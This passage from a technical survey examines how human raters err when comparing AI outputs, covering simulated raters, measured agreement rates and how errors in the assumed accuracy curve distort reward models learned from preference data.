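Here u(t) is the payoff from answering "right" instead of "left", p′(t) is the slope of the curve, and c is how much effort attention takes. The second term penalises steep curves because telling similar stimuli apart takes effort. A curve that jumped from 0 to 1 at the midpoint would be perfectly accurate, but its penalty would be infinite. When all stimuli are equally likely and each correct answer earns the same amount, the best curve is S-shaped and never quite reaches 0 or 1, so some errors remain even for the strongest stimuli. Higher payoffs make the curve steeper in the middle and reduce the errors at its ends.

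Zhang simulated answers at four payoff levels, each double the last, and fitted a logistic curve with lapses to the answers. The estimated error floor fell from about 21% at the lowest payoff to 10%, 3% and 0.9%, while the sensitivity, k, roughly doubled. No people took part, so these numbers only illustrate the theory. If the theory holds for raters, paying more for accurate comparisons would both lower the floor and raise k, and a lapse rate measured in one labelling project might not apply to another.

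### Ties, skipped pairs and the raters of B-Pref

Lee and colleagues objected to testing training methods only on perfect oracles, since people are fallible in several ways. B-Pref therefore has six simulated raters:

| Rater | How it differs from a perfect oracle |
|---|---|
| Oracle | No difference |
| Stoc | Chooses by the logistic curve with k = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
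| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have a total reward below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the gap is below a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives each step of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the next step |

A single program can combine all of these behaviours. It first checks whether to skip the pair, then whether to call a tie. If it does neither, it draws a choice from the logistic curve and flips it with probability ε. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledged that real human behaviour may not match any single simulated rater. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy comparisons, used the same definitions for every rater except Stoc.

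They tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and ran each combination ten times. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, which replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, didn't help.

Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle on the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot. This may be because the oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equal in quality, which pushes apart scores that should be close. A tie that counts as half a vote for each clip pulls the scores together, because the loss is lowest when they are equal.

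The same idea works for a fallible rater who declares a tie whenever the difference she perceives is smaller than a threshold τ. With logistic noise, she chooses A with probability σ(Δ − τ), chooses B with probability σ(−Δ − τ), and otherwise declares a tie. If the true gap Δ is 1 and τ is 0.5, she chooses A 62% of the time, chooses B 18% of the time, and declares a tie the remaining 20%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, a standard reward model fits a gap of 0.94, close to the true value. If the developer discards the ties, the fitted gap is 1.23.

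Skipping has a different effect, because B-Pref's Skip rater skips comparisons based on the quality of both clips, not the gap between them. If both clips show a robot lying on the ground, this rater gives no answer, even when one is slightly better. The reward model then gets no direct information about which failures are worse.

### Simulated crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm

Language models have no hidden game score for an oracle to look up. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used other language models as simulated raters, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying people. Its first simulated rater was a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

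The GPT-4 rater was much more consistent than the people it was meant to imitate. Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency as how often one answer differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for the crowdworkers and 10% for GPT-4. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models with different prompts, including one that favoured long outputs and one that favoured short ones. This raised the rate to 26%. For training data, they also flipped 25% of the answers, which raised it to 43%, above the human level.

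They produced the flips by replacing half of the answers with coin tosses. The simulated raters therefore had a lapse rate of 50%, five times what Christiano and colleagues had assumed for people. Using coin tosses also halved the cost, because the language models had to judge only half of the pairs.

The added noise changed the training results. When Dubois and colleagues trained on human comparisons and optimised the policy for higher and higher reward-model scores, the share of its outputs that people preferred to those of an older OpenAI model rose and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation of the reward model. It also appeared in training with the noisy pool of raters, but not with the single GPT-4 rater. With GPT-4 as the rater, picking the best of 1,024 outputs looked much better than reinforcement learning, which contradicted the results with people.

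The researchers used best-of-n selection to test the pool of raters and the label flips separately. Without flips, neither the single GPT-4 rater nor the pool of 13 showed over-optimisation. With flips, even the single rater appeared to show it, and the effect was strongest with the pool. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation, so the figure is not an estimate of how often crowdworkers err.

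The experiment shows that random error can cause over-optimisation on its own, but it can't rule out other causes in human data. The same pool of raters, without the flips, also judged the finished policies. If every rater wrongly favoured some kind of output, the policy would learn to produce it and the judges would reward it, so the error would not appear as a decline. The crowdworkers and the simulated raters did share some preferences of this kind. Both chose the longer output more than 60% of the time and favoured outputs with lists.

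Realistic noise also made the simulator a poor source of training data for a finished product. People preferred the starting model's outputs to the older OpenAI model's 44% of the time. This figure was 43% after training on the noisy simulator, 50% after training on the consistent GPT-4 rater, and 55% after training on human comparisons. However, the noisy simulator's ranking of methods and models closely matched the ranking from human data, so it worked well for comparing training methods.

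### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Raters probably make fewer errors when comparing two short poems than two long explanations of tax law, even if the quality gap is the same. A curve that depends only on the gap can't represent this difference. B-Pref's Myopic rater is an early exception to this kind of curve, since it misjudges clips with misleading endings and judges other clips correctly.

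Xu and colleagues give every pair its own flip rate. They assume that the rater first forms a judgement according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that something then flips it with probability

ε = σ(w · h + w₀)

Here h is a list of features of the pair, and training estimates the weights w and the constant w₀. The features are the average and the difference, across the two outputs, of length, how unpredictable the policy finds the text, and the policy's implicit score. Long or unpredictable texts are harder to read, so Xu and colleagues expect more errors on them. If the poems and the tax explanations both have a gap of 2, with flip rates of 5% and 25%, the rater's accuracy is 84% on the poems and 69% on the explanations.

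Recent simulations mostly extend the older curves. Zhang fits a logistic curve with lapses, and Xu and colleagues keep Bradley–Terry for the rater's underlying judgement. They attribute most noise to external causes, such as distraction or tampering with the labels, rather than to errors in the judgement itself. This doesn't describe well a rater who reads a tax explanation carefully but misses a false claim.

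Their flip rate also doesn't depend on which output the rater chose, because the features it uses are the same either way. A large difference in length can make errors more frequent, but it doesn't make raters more likely to vote wrongly for the longer output than for the shorter one. The model can therefore represent a rater who finds long texts tiring, but not one who always picks the longer text.

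## How accurate are people in practice?

Researchers can't count how often raters pick the better of two poems about goldfish, because nobody knows the poems' true scores. They usually publish agreement rates instead. For comparisons of two pieces of text, most of these rates lie between 60% and 85%. The rates are hard to compare with each other because they depend on how close in quality the outputs were, whose answers the researchers compared, and how they handled ties.

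### Agreement rates in the early papers

OpenAI published some of the first figures on rater accuracy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), where raters picked the best of four outputs. They made the same choice as a researcher 38% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 44% of the time for a sentiment task. Random guessing would produce a match 25% of the time.

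A year later, OpenAI worked much more closely with its raters. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid raters by the hour, trained them on shared examples, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point scale. The researchers measured agreement by which summary each rater preferred, ignoring confidence and excluding comparisons where either rater was indifferent. In the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time.

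On summaries written by a single model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins overlap, and the researchers had selected the raters partly for agreeing with them, so these figures don't show that the raters were better judges than the researchers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the screened raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

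*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported a lower rate. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and could not declare a tie. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Anthropic had chosen its main crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by how often they agreed with the researchers.

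In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), agreement between raters depends heavily on whether ties are counted. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions. They agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons without ties and 63% with them. On the second turn, they agreed on 82% and 67%. Chance agreement is also higher without ties, at 50% compared with 33% when a tie is a third possible answer. Dropping ties removes many of the closest pairs, so the higher figures come from an easier task.

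### Agreement rates since 2024

Most newer figures are no higher. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student raters agreed on 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, accepted only raters who had judged at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly. Their average agreement still ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

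*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used ratings instead of comparisons. Its 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot replies, with about five people per reply. The agreement between each person and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. OpenAI's o3, a language model, agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they tended to side with o3.

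Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 answers to each of 500 comparisons between outputs for open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their answers were split almost evenly among all the options. Such prompts may have no single better output, a possibility covered in the discussion of conflicting wants.

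### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each rater picks the better output with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

accuracy = p = ½ · (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1))

An agreement rate of 75% then implies an accuracy of 85%. But the same 75% fits other accuracies if some pairs are harder than others, or if raters share mistakes:

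| Pairs in the dataset | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 75% | 85% |
| Half obvious, half coin flips | 75% | 75% |
| 30% obvious, 50% coin flips, 20% where everyone makes the same mistake | 75% | 55% |
| Half coin flips, half where everyone makes the same mistake | 75% | 25% |

If everyone made the same mistake on every pair, agreement would be 100% and accuracy zero.

The first two rows give the limits on average accuracy if at least half of raters choose the better output on every pair. When a share p of raters choose the better output, two raters agree with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)². Because of the square, a mixture of easy and hard pairs produces more agreement than equally hard pairs with the same average accuracy. So average accuracy can't be higher than the p that gives the observed agreement rate in this formula, or lower than the agreement rate itself. The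 range is 72% to 83% for Stiennon and colleagues' raters, who agreed 72% of the time, and 81% to 89% for Zheng and colleagues' study, where agreement was 81%, though the second range applies only to comparisons without ties.

Papers on noisy preference data often put the share of wrong labels at 20–40%. Figures like this count every disagreement with a reference as the rater's error, although the reference can be wrong too. Counted this way, Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement becomes an error rate of 37%, and the 77% agreement between OpenAI's raters and researchers becomes 23%. If OpenAI's researchers made independent errors on equally hard pairs, their 73% agreement with each other would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. Raters who agreed with them 77% of the time would then be right about 90% of the time, an error rate of about 10%.

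More answers per pair can show whether difficulty varies, but three aren't enough, because three raters all agree on 62.5% of pairs in both of the first two rows of the table. Four raters all agree on 53% of pairs in the first row and 56% in the second. With 25 raters, votes on equally hard pairs would split about 21 to 4, while the mixed dataset would have many unanimous pairs and many split nearly evenly. The splits in Jiang and colleagues' data vary widely, so pairs for open-ended prompts can't all be equally hard, and the simple formula would overstate accuracy on them.

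In Stiennon and colleagues' study, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and all raters equally accurate, majority voting should raise agreement to 78%. If each pair were either obvious or a coin flip, it shouldn't raise agreement at all. The result suggests that many of the summary pairs were hard but still had an answer that people tended to prefer. It doesn't show that this answer was right, because raters and researchers may share the same tastes.

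### Does accuracy rise with the quality gap?

All the smooth curves in the previous section assume that people are more accurate when the gap in quality is larger, and agreement between people fits that assumption. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained policy. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a summary from a less-trained model and one written by a person. If the pairs within each group were equally hard, these rates correspond to accuracies of 77% and 89%. A logistic rater with k = 1 would reach those accuracies at gaps of 1.2 and 2.1.

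A constant flip rate doesn't fit this difference, because it predicts the same agreement for both groups. The two points aren't enough to tell a logistic curve from a probit curve or a curve with lapses, since nobody measured the gaps separately. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but the discussion meant their answers were no longer independent.

Zheng and colleagues plotted agreement between people and GPT-4 against the difference in win rate between the two models that wrote the answers. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. This is the closest of these results to an accuracy curve, but it also reflects GPT-4's mistakes. It is partly circular too, because one model can only have a far higher win rate if the judges mostly agree that its answers are better.

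Agreement close to 100% at the top of that plot suggests a lower lapse rate for these raters than Christiano and colleagues assumed, at least with ties excluded. If raters erred in 5% of comparisons however large the gap, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they would agree with even a perfect judge at most 95% of the time.

At the other end of the range, Jiang and colleagues kept only the pairs that many raters had called similar in quality. On these pairs, scores from language models and reward models tracked human preferences less well. This result measures how well the models predict people's preferences, not how accurate people are. Some decline is inevitable, because random error accounts for more of the variation when the real differences are small.

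Recent work often assumes the logistic curve instead of measuring it. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the logistic function to convert score differences from a reward model, trained on over five million human comparisons, into preference probabilities. Their fitted probabilities were off by one to three percentage points on average, but they checked them against the output of that same function rather than human votes. The reward model agreed with people's held-out votes at a rate they describe as comparable to 68–81%, depending on the subject.

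Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in Atari games. These rates measure accuracy because the games have true scores, but they are averages over all score gaps, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the size of the gap. None of the agreement rates above measures accuracy on text, such as how often raters pick the correct one of two maths solutions.

### Expertise, wording, time, length and order

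In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups judged the same 209 pairs and could also answer "same quality". Highly educated staff with several rounds of training gave the same answer as an AI judge 64% of the time. Raters hired from the general public matched it 44% of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would match it 33% of the time. Training changed the answers, but the 20-point gap doesn't measure a difference in accuracy, because the reference was an AI. The staff may have learned to apply criteria that the AI also used.

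Selecting raters has a less certain effect than training them. Ouyang and colleagues' unscreened raters agreed with each other more than their screened ones did, although the screening test was also meant to select for qualities other than agreement. Leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement didn't make Stiennon and colleagues' reward model more accurate. They also found that low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones, but still worth including. This makes sense if even the weaker raters were right more often than not.

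Similar raters can agree more often when asked a narrower question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% when a single question covered both. If a reply is useful but risky, a single question makes each rater decide how to weigh the two qualities, and people weigh them differently. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement, but the developer then has to do the weighing.

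There is less evidence about how the time people spend on a judgement affects their accuracy. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that its crowdworkers may have lacked specialist knowledge or spent too little time on each reply, but it did not measure either effect. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered quickly, but they were judging short clips, so their speed is weak evidence of how long someone needs to check two essays.

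Length affects what people choose. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7, the first three sentences of each article averaged 6.23 and the human-written summaries averaged 5.54. The three-sentence openings were about 50% longer, and longer summaries got higher marks for coverage. Raters may reasonably prefer more information, so we can't tell from these scores whether length makes them less accurate. The section on shared mistakes covers when a preference for length becomes an error.

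The best-known measurements of order effects are for AI judges. Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers and found that, of the three language models they tested, only GPT-4 kept its verdict more than 60% of the time. They did not run the same test on people. Developers can reduce the effect of order on their data by randomising it. A rater who picks the first answer whenever she is unsure will then favour each output equally often, so her habit still makes her less accurate but acts as random error.

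### Do raters give the same answer twice?

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement and asked them to reconsider. Raters called the judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had presumably noticed a mistake in their original choice, while others may just have found GPT-4 persuasive.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Respondents with no opinion had answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot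 from whatever they happen to notice.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings from 0 to 100, not comparisons. The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and called the pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

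The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies, so about half involved different replies that may have deserved different marks. An appendix also gives a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a far larger pool of pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave inconsistent ratings to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the sample shows how much a person's ratings can vary but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

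PluriHarms compared ratings of requests that were meant to be equivalent apart from their wording. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. That share ranged from 5% for one pair of prompts to 24% for two ways of asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one 7.9% of the time. If each pair of ratings were treated as a comparison, the error rate would be at least 7.9%. However, a single researcher decided which prompt was worse, and there were only seven pairs in total.

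Li and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measure inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of equally large random samples of all her ratings. The measure doesn't compare repeated answers to the same prompt, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme can count as inconsistent. PluriHarms contains both kinds of request, because its prompts were generated to cover every level of harm.

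Ghafouri and colleagues decided each verdict by repeatedly drawing five raters for the prompt and taking the majority, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts (28 of 150), so filtering out the less consistent raters probably changes closer to 11% of verdicts.

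Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose prompts to emphasise borderline cases, with about 64% from the middle three of eleven harm levels. When raters are almost evenly divided, any change in who is asked can change the majority. Counting the verdicts that change when a random half of the raters is removed would give a useful baseline, but the description of the test doesn't include one.

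The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes ratings too lenient, a bias that averaging over more raters wouldn't correct. But strict raters may look consistent because they rate nearly everything in a harmful theme close to 100. Having the same raters rate the same prompts again would distinguish these explanations.

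Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that better noise models could handle inconsistency, for example by giving each rater her own k. They argue that such models treat a person with no preference and a person whose preference depends on the wording as if they differed only in how noisy their answers are, although the first person's answer should be discarded and the second person should be asked a better question. They also reject inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model, and they accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

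They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, which they estimate would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If a rater gives the same answer 75% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeated comparisons would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone answering at random, but not to rank raters who are all fairly careful.

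## Does it matter if the assumed curve is wrong?

Fitting the wrong accuracy curve distorts the distances between scores. It can also put outputs in the wrong order, even with unlimited data.

Suppose four goldfish poems have true scores of 5 (A), 4.8 (B), 2.4 (D) and 0 (C). Raters follow the logistic curve, except that they lapse on 10% of comparisons. The developer collects a huge number of comparisons of only three pairs and fits a plain Bradley–Terry model to them.

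| Pair | True gap | Raters choose the better poem | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5 | 94.4% | 2.8 |
| B and D | 2.4 | 87.5% | 1.9 |
| D and C | 2.4 | 87.5% | 1.9 |

The last two gaps together put B 3.9 above C, while A is only 2.8 above C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that 74% of raters would choose B, when 54% would actually choose A.

Lapses have this effect because they shrink a large gap more than a medium one. Under the plain logistic curve, accidental choices of C count as evidence of a smaller gap. With an error floor of 5%, a direct comparison with C can never produce a fitted gap above 2.9. B's fitted lead over C is larger than A's because it is the sum of two medium gaps. Even if A's true score were 100, the fit would still rank it below B.

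The fitted model predicts the raters' answers on all three pairs exactly, so the developer could not detect the error from these data. The error would show only if raters also compared at least one of the other three pairs.

### Why balanced comparisons protect the order

At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each score balance, so each poem's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If raters compare all six pairs equally often, a poem with a higher fitted score has more predicted wins, so the fitted scores rank the poems by their total wins.

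Total wins follow the true order for any curve that rises with the gap. A does better than B against both C and D, and wins more than half of its comparisons with B. In the example, the average win rates are 79% for A, 76% for B, 37% for D and 8% for C. The fit gets the order right, placing A 3.5 above C, B 3.3 above and D 1.6 above, but the distances are still too small.

This argument requires a separate score for every poem and the same curve for every pair. Real data is far from balanced. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that datasets for language models typically compare each output only once. The reward model has to use similarities between outputs to rank those that were never compared directly, so the ranking can depend on which kinds of output the developer paired.

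### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the standard loss learns from any set of comparisons, whether or not raters follow Bradley–Terry. Let P(y, y′) be the share of records in which y beat y′ for a given prompt. The data fits Bradley–Terry exactly if each output has a positive number h(y) such that, for every pair in the data,

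P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

This means odds must multiply along a chain. In the example, odds of 7 to 1 for B over D and for D over C imply 49 to 1 for B over C, but raters who lapse would give only 16 to 1. The three pairs in the data pass the test because there is no fourth pair inconsistent with them.

Some methods of collecting data guarantee a fit. If the developer draws the winning output from one source and the losing output from another, independently of each other, Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds, with the score

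r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources produce y. For example, a developer might label every poem from a strong model as the winner over a poem from a weak one. A poem that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak model then gets a score of log 3, or 1.1. The fit is perfect, but the score measures how typical a poem is of the strong model, which is not necessarily how good it is. Creating the winner by editing the loser breaks the independence, so Bradley–Terry may not suit such data. Preferences that form a circle don't fit either.

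When the data doesn't fit, the standard loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals

constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL(actual choice probabilities ‖ fitted ones)

Here Z is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the scores. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so a pair that nobody compared has no influence. If raters follow Bradley–Terry, the weights don't affect the ideal fit on the compared pairs. Otherwise, two developers who ask the same raters about the same poems can end up with different rankings because they chose different pairs.

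Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong curve with 16 artificial items and two sets of choice probabilities. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other didn't, but both had the same closest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second, because more data can't remove the part of the error that comes from using the wrong model.

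The choice of pairs matters even when the curve is right, because data is limited. Pukdee and colleagues define "connectivity", which is low when two reward models could agree about almost all the compared pairs but disagree about the outputs the developer will use them on. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. Two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test data and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP, which had much higher connectivity, gave 78%, and UltraFeedback's own training data gave 82%. With only four datasets, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

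### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly. That is enough for best-of-n selection, which picks the same output however the scores are stretched. A policy trained with a KL penalty also needs the gaps between scores to be right, because the ideal policy depends on exp(r/β). In the balanced version of the four-poem example, the order is right but the gap between A and C shrinks from 5 to 3.5. With β = 1, training should multiply the odds of A over C by 148, but it multiplies them by only 32.

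They also prove that a reward model that predicts raters' choices closely enough will rank most pairs correctly. The proof assumes only that accuracy rises with the quality gap, so it covers the logistic and probit curves and also lapses. However, the reward model must match more than 85% of raters' answers. No model could do that for OpenAI's summary raters, who agreed with each other 72% of the time, because 83% is the most any model could predict for a group with that level of agreement. Predicting the compared pairs well also isn't enough when the choice of pairs is unbalanced. For example, the fit that ranked B above A picked the raters' favourite in all three pairs it had seen.

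As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single poem whether raters chose or rejected it. The log-odds of "chosen" serve as the poem's score. A developer can use any standard classification method for this, but the score doesn't account for how good each poem's opponent was. In the example, A won 94% of its comparisons and B won 87.5%, so the classifier would rank them correctly, but only because A had the weaker opponent. If the developer had paired B with C and A with D, B would have won 94% and A 89%. The classifier would then wrongly rank B first, while Bradley–Terry would still rank A first. Pairing outputs at random avoids this problem.

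Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets. They used existing reward models as raters, with errors in 5% to 38% of comparisons, and measured how much best-of-500 selection improved the outputs. The classifiers generally did better, and their results fell less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

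The simulated raters in these runs chose by the logistic curve σ(kΔ), so Bradley–Terry assumed the right curve, apart from its scale. The runs therefore don't show that a classifier works better when the assumed curve is wrong. The classifier's advantage must have another cause, perhaps that it makes better use of limited, noisy data.

The simulated raters also compared responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality. Simulated raters can make these comparisons easily because they score every response on one scale, but a person may have no sensible answer when asked whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law.

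### Learning without a link function

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids choosing a link function by not estimating scores. It changes all the policy's parameters slightly, in a random direction, then samples outputs from the old and changed policies and asks raters repeatedly which set is better. If the changed policy wins most of the votes, the method moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Then it tries a new random direction.

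The vote shows which policy is better but not by how much, so the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter. The curve must be smooth, rise with the gap, have a positive slope at zero and be symmetric between the two sides. A logistic curve with lapses meets these conditions, but a rater who always picks the longer output doesn't, because her answers don't depend on the gap.

A majority of votes can still favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy always writes poems that score 5, while 60% of another's poems score 0 and the rest score 20. The second policy has the higher average, at 8, but loses about 60% of comparisons between single poems. Zhang and Ying therefore ask raters to compare batches of outputs by average quality. Larger batches solve the problem in theory, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average many outputs accurately.

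Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that no small change would improve, up to a limit set by how well raters can distinguish similar policies. Halving the part of the error bound that comes from the votes takes 16 times as many votes at each step. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters. We can therefore conclude little from it about training a large language model this way.

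### When small errors stay small

The examples so far used curves that differ noticeably from the truth. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Like Chan and colleagues, they studied inference from a person's actions, not from comparisons.

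Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible. The constructed person differs from the model only at the recorded actions. If the actions are steering angles, for example, a change within a very narrow range around each recorded angle barely affects the person's behaviour as a whole, but the inference can go badly wrong because it uses only those angles. Hong and colleagues think a person's differences from the model are unlikely to coincide with the recorded actions in this way in practice.

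Their second result gives a condition that rules it out:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

If the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least some positive constant c, then halving the error in the human model halves the upper limit on the squared error in the reward. Roughly, this condition means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, but they report that many natural biases satisfy it. In their simulations and in a lunar-landing game with human players, small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

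A rater who follows a logistic curve but sometimes lapses would break this condition. As the gap grows, the log-probability that she picks the worse output levels off at log 0.05, whereas the condition requires it to fall ever faster. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the curve that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

Even under the plain logistic curve, the fitted gap is much more sensitive to errors in observed accuracy when the true gap is large. If the observed accuracy is one percentage point too low, the fitted gap changes by only 0.04 when the poems are equally good, but drops from 5 to 4.1 when the true gap is 5. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own theory and recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in quality.

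### Judging results or decisions

The curve can also be right while Δ measures the wrong thing. When raters compare clips of a robot, the standard model takes Δ to be the difference between the clips' summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were. They measure this by regret, which is the reward that the decisions cost compared with the best possible behaviour. When each action has a predictable result,

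regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total future reward available from a situation to someone who acts perfectly. The probability of choosing clip 1 is then σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. In the second clip, the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4, compared with 0 in the first. The regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip.

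Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a simple delivery game. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, and it led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this in several situations, for example when raters make no errors. But the regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder in a task they don't know well.

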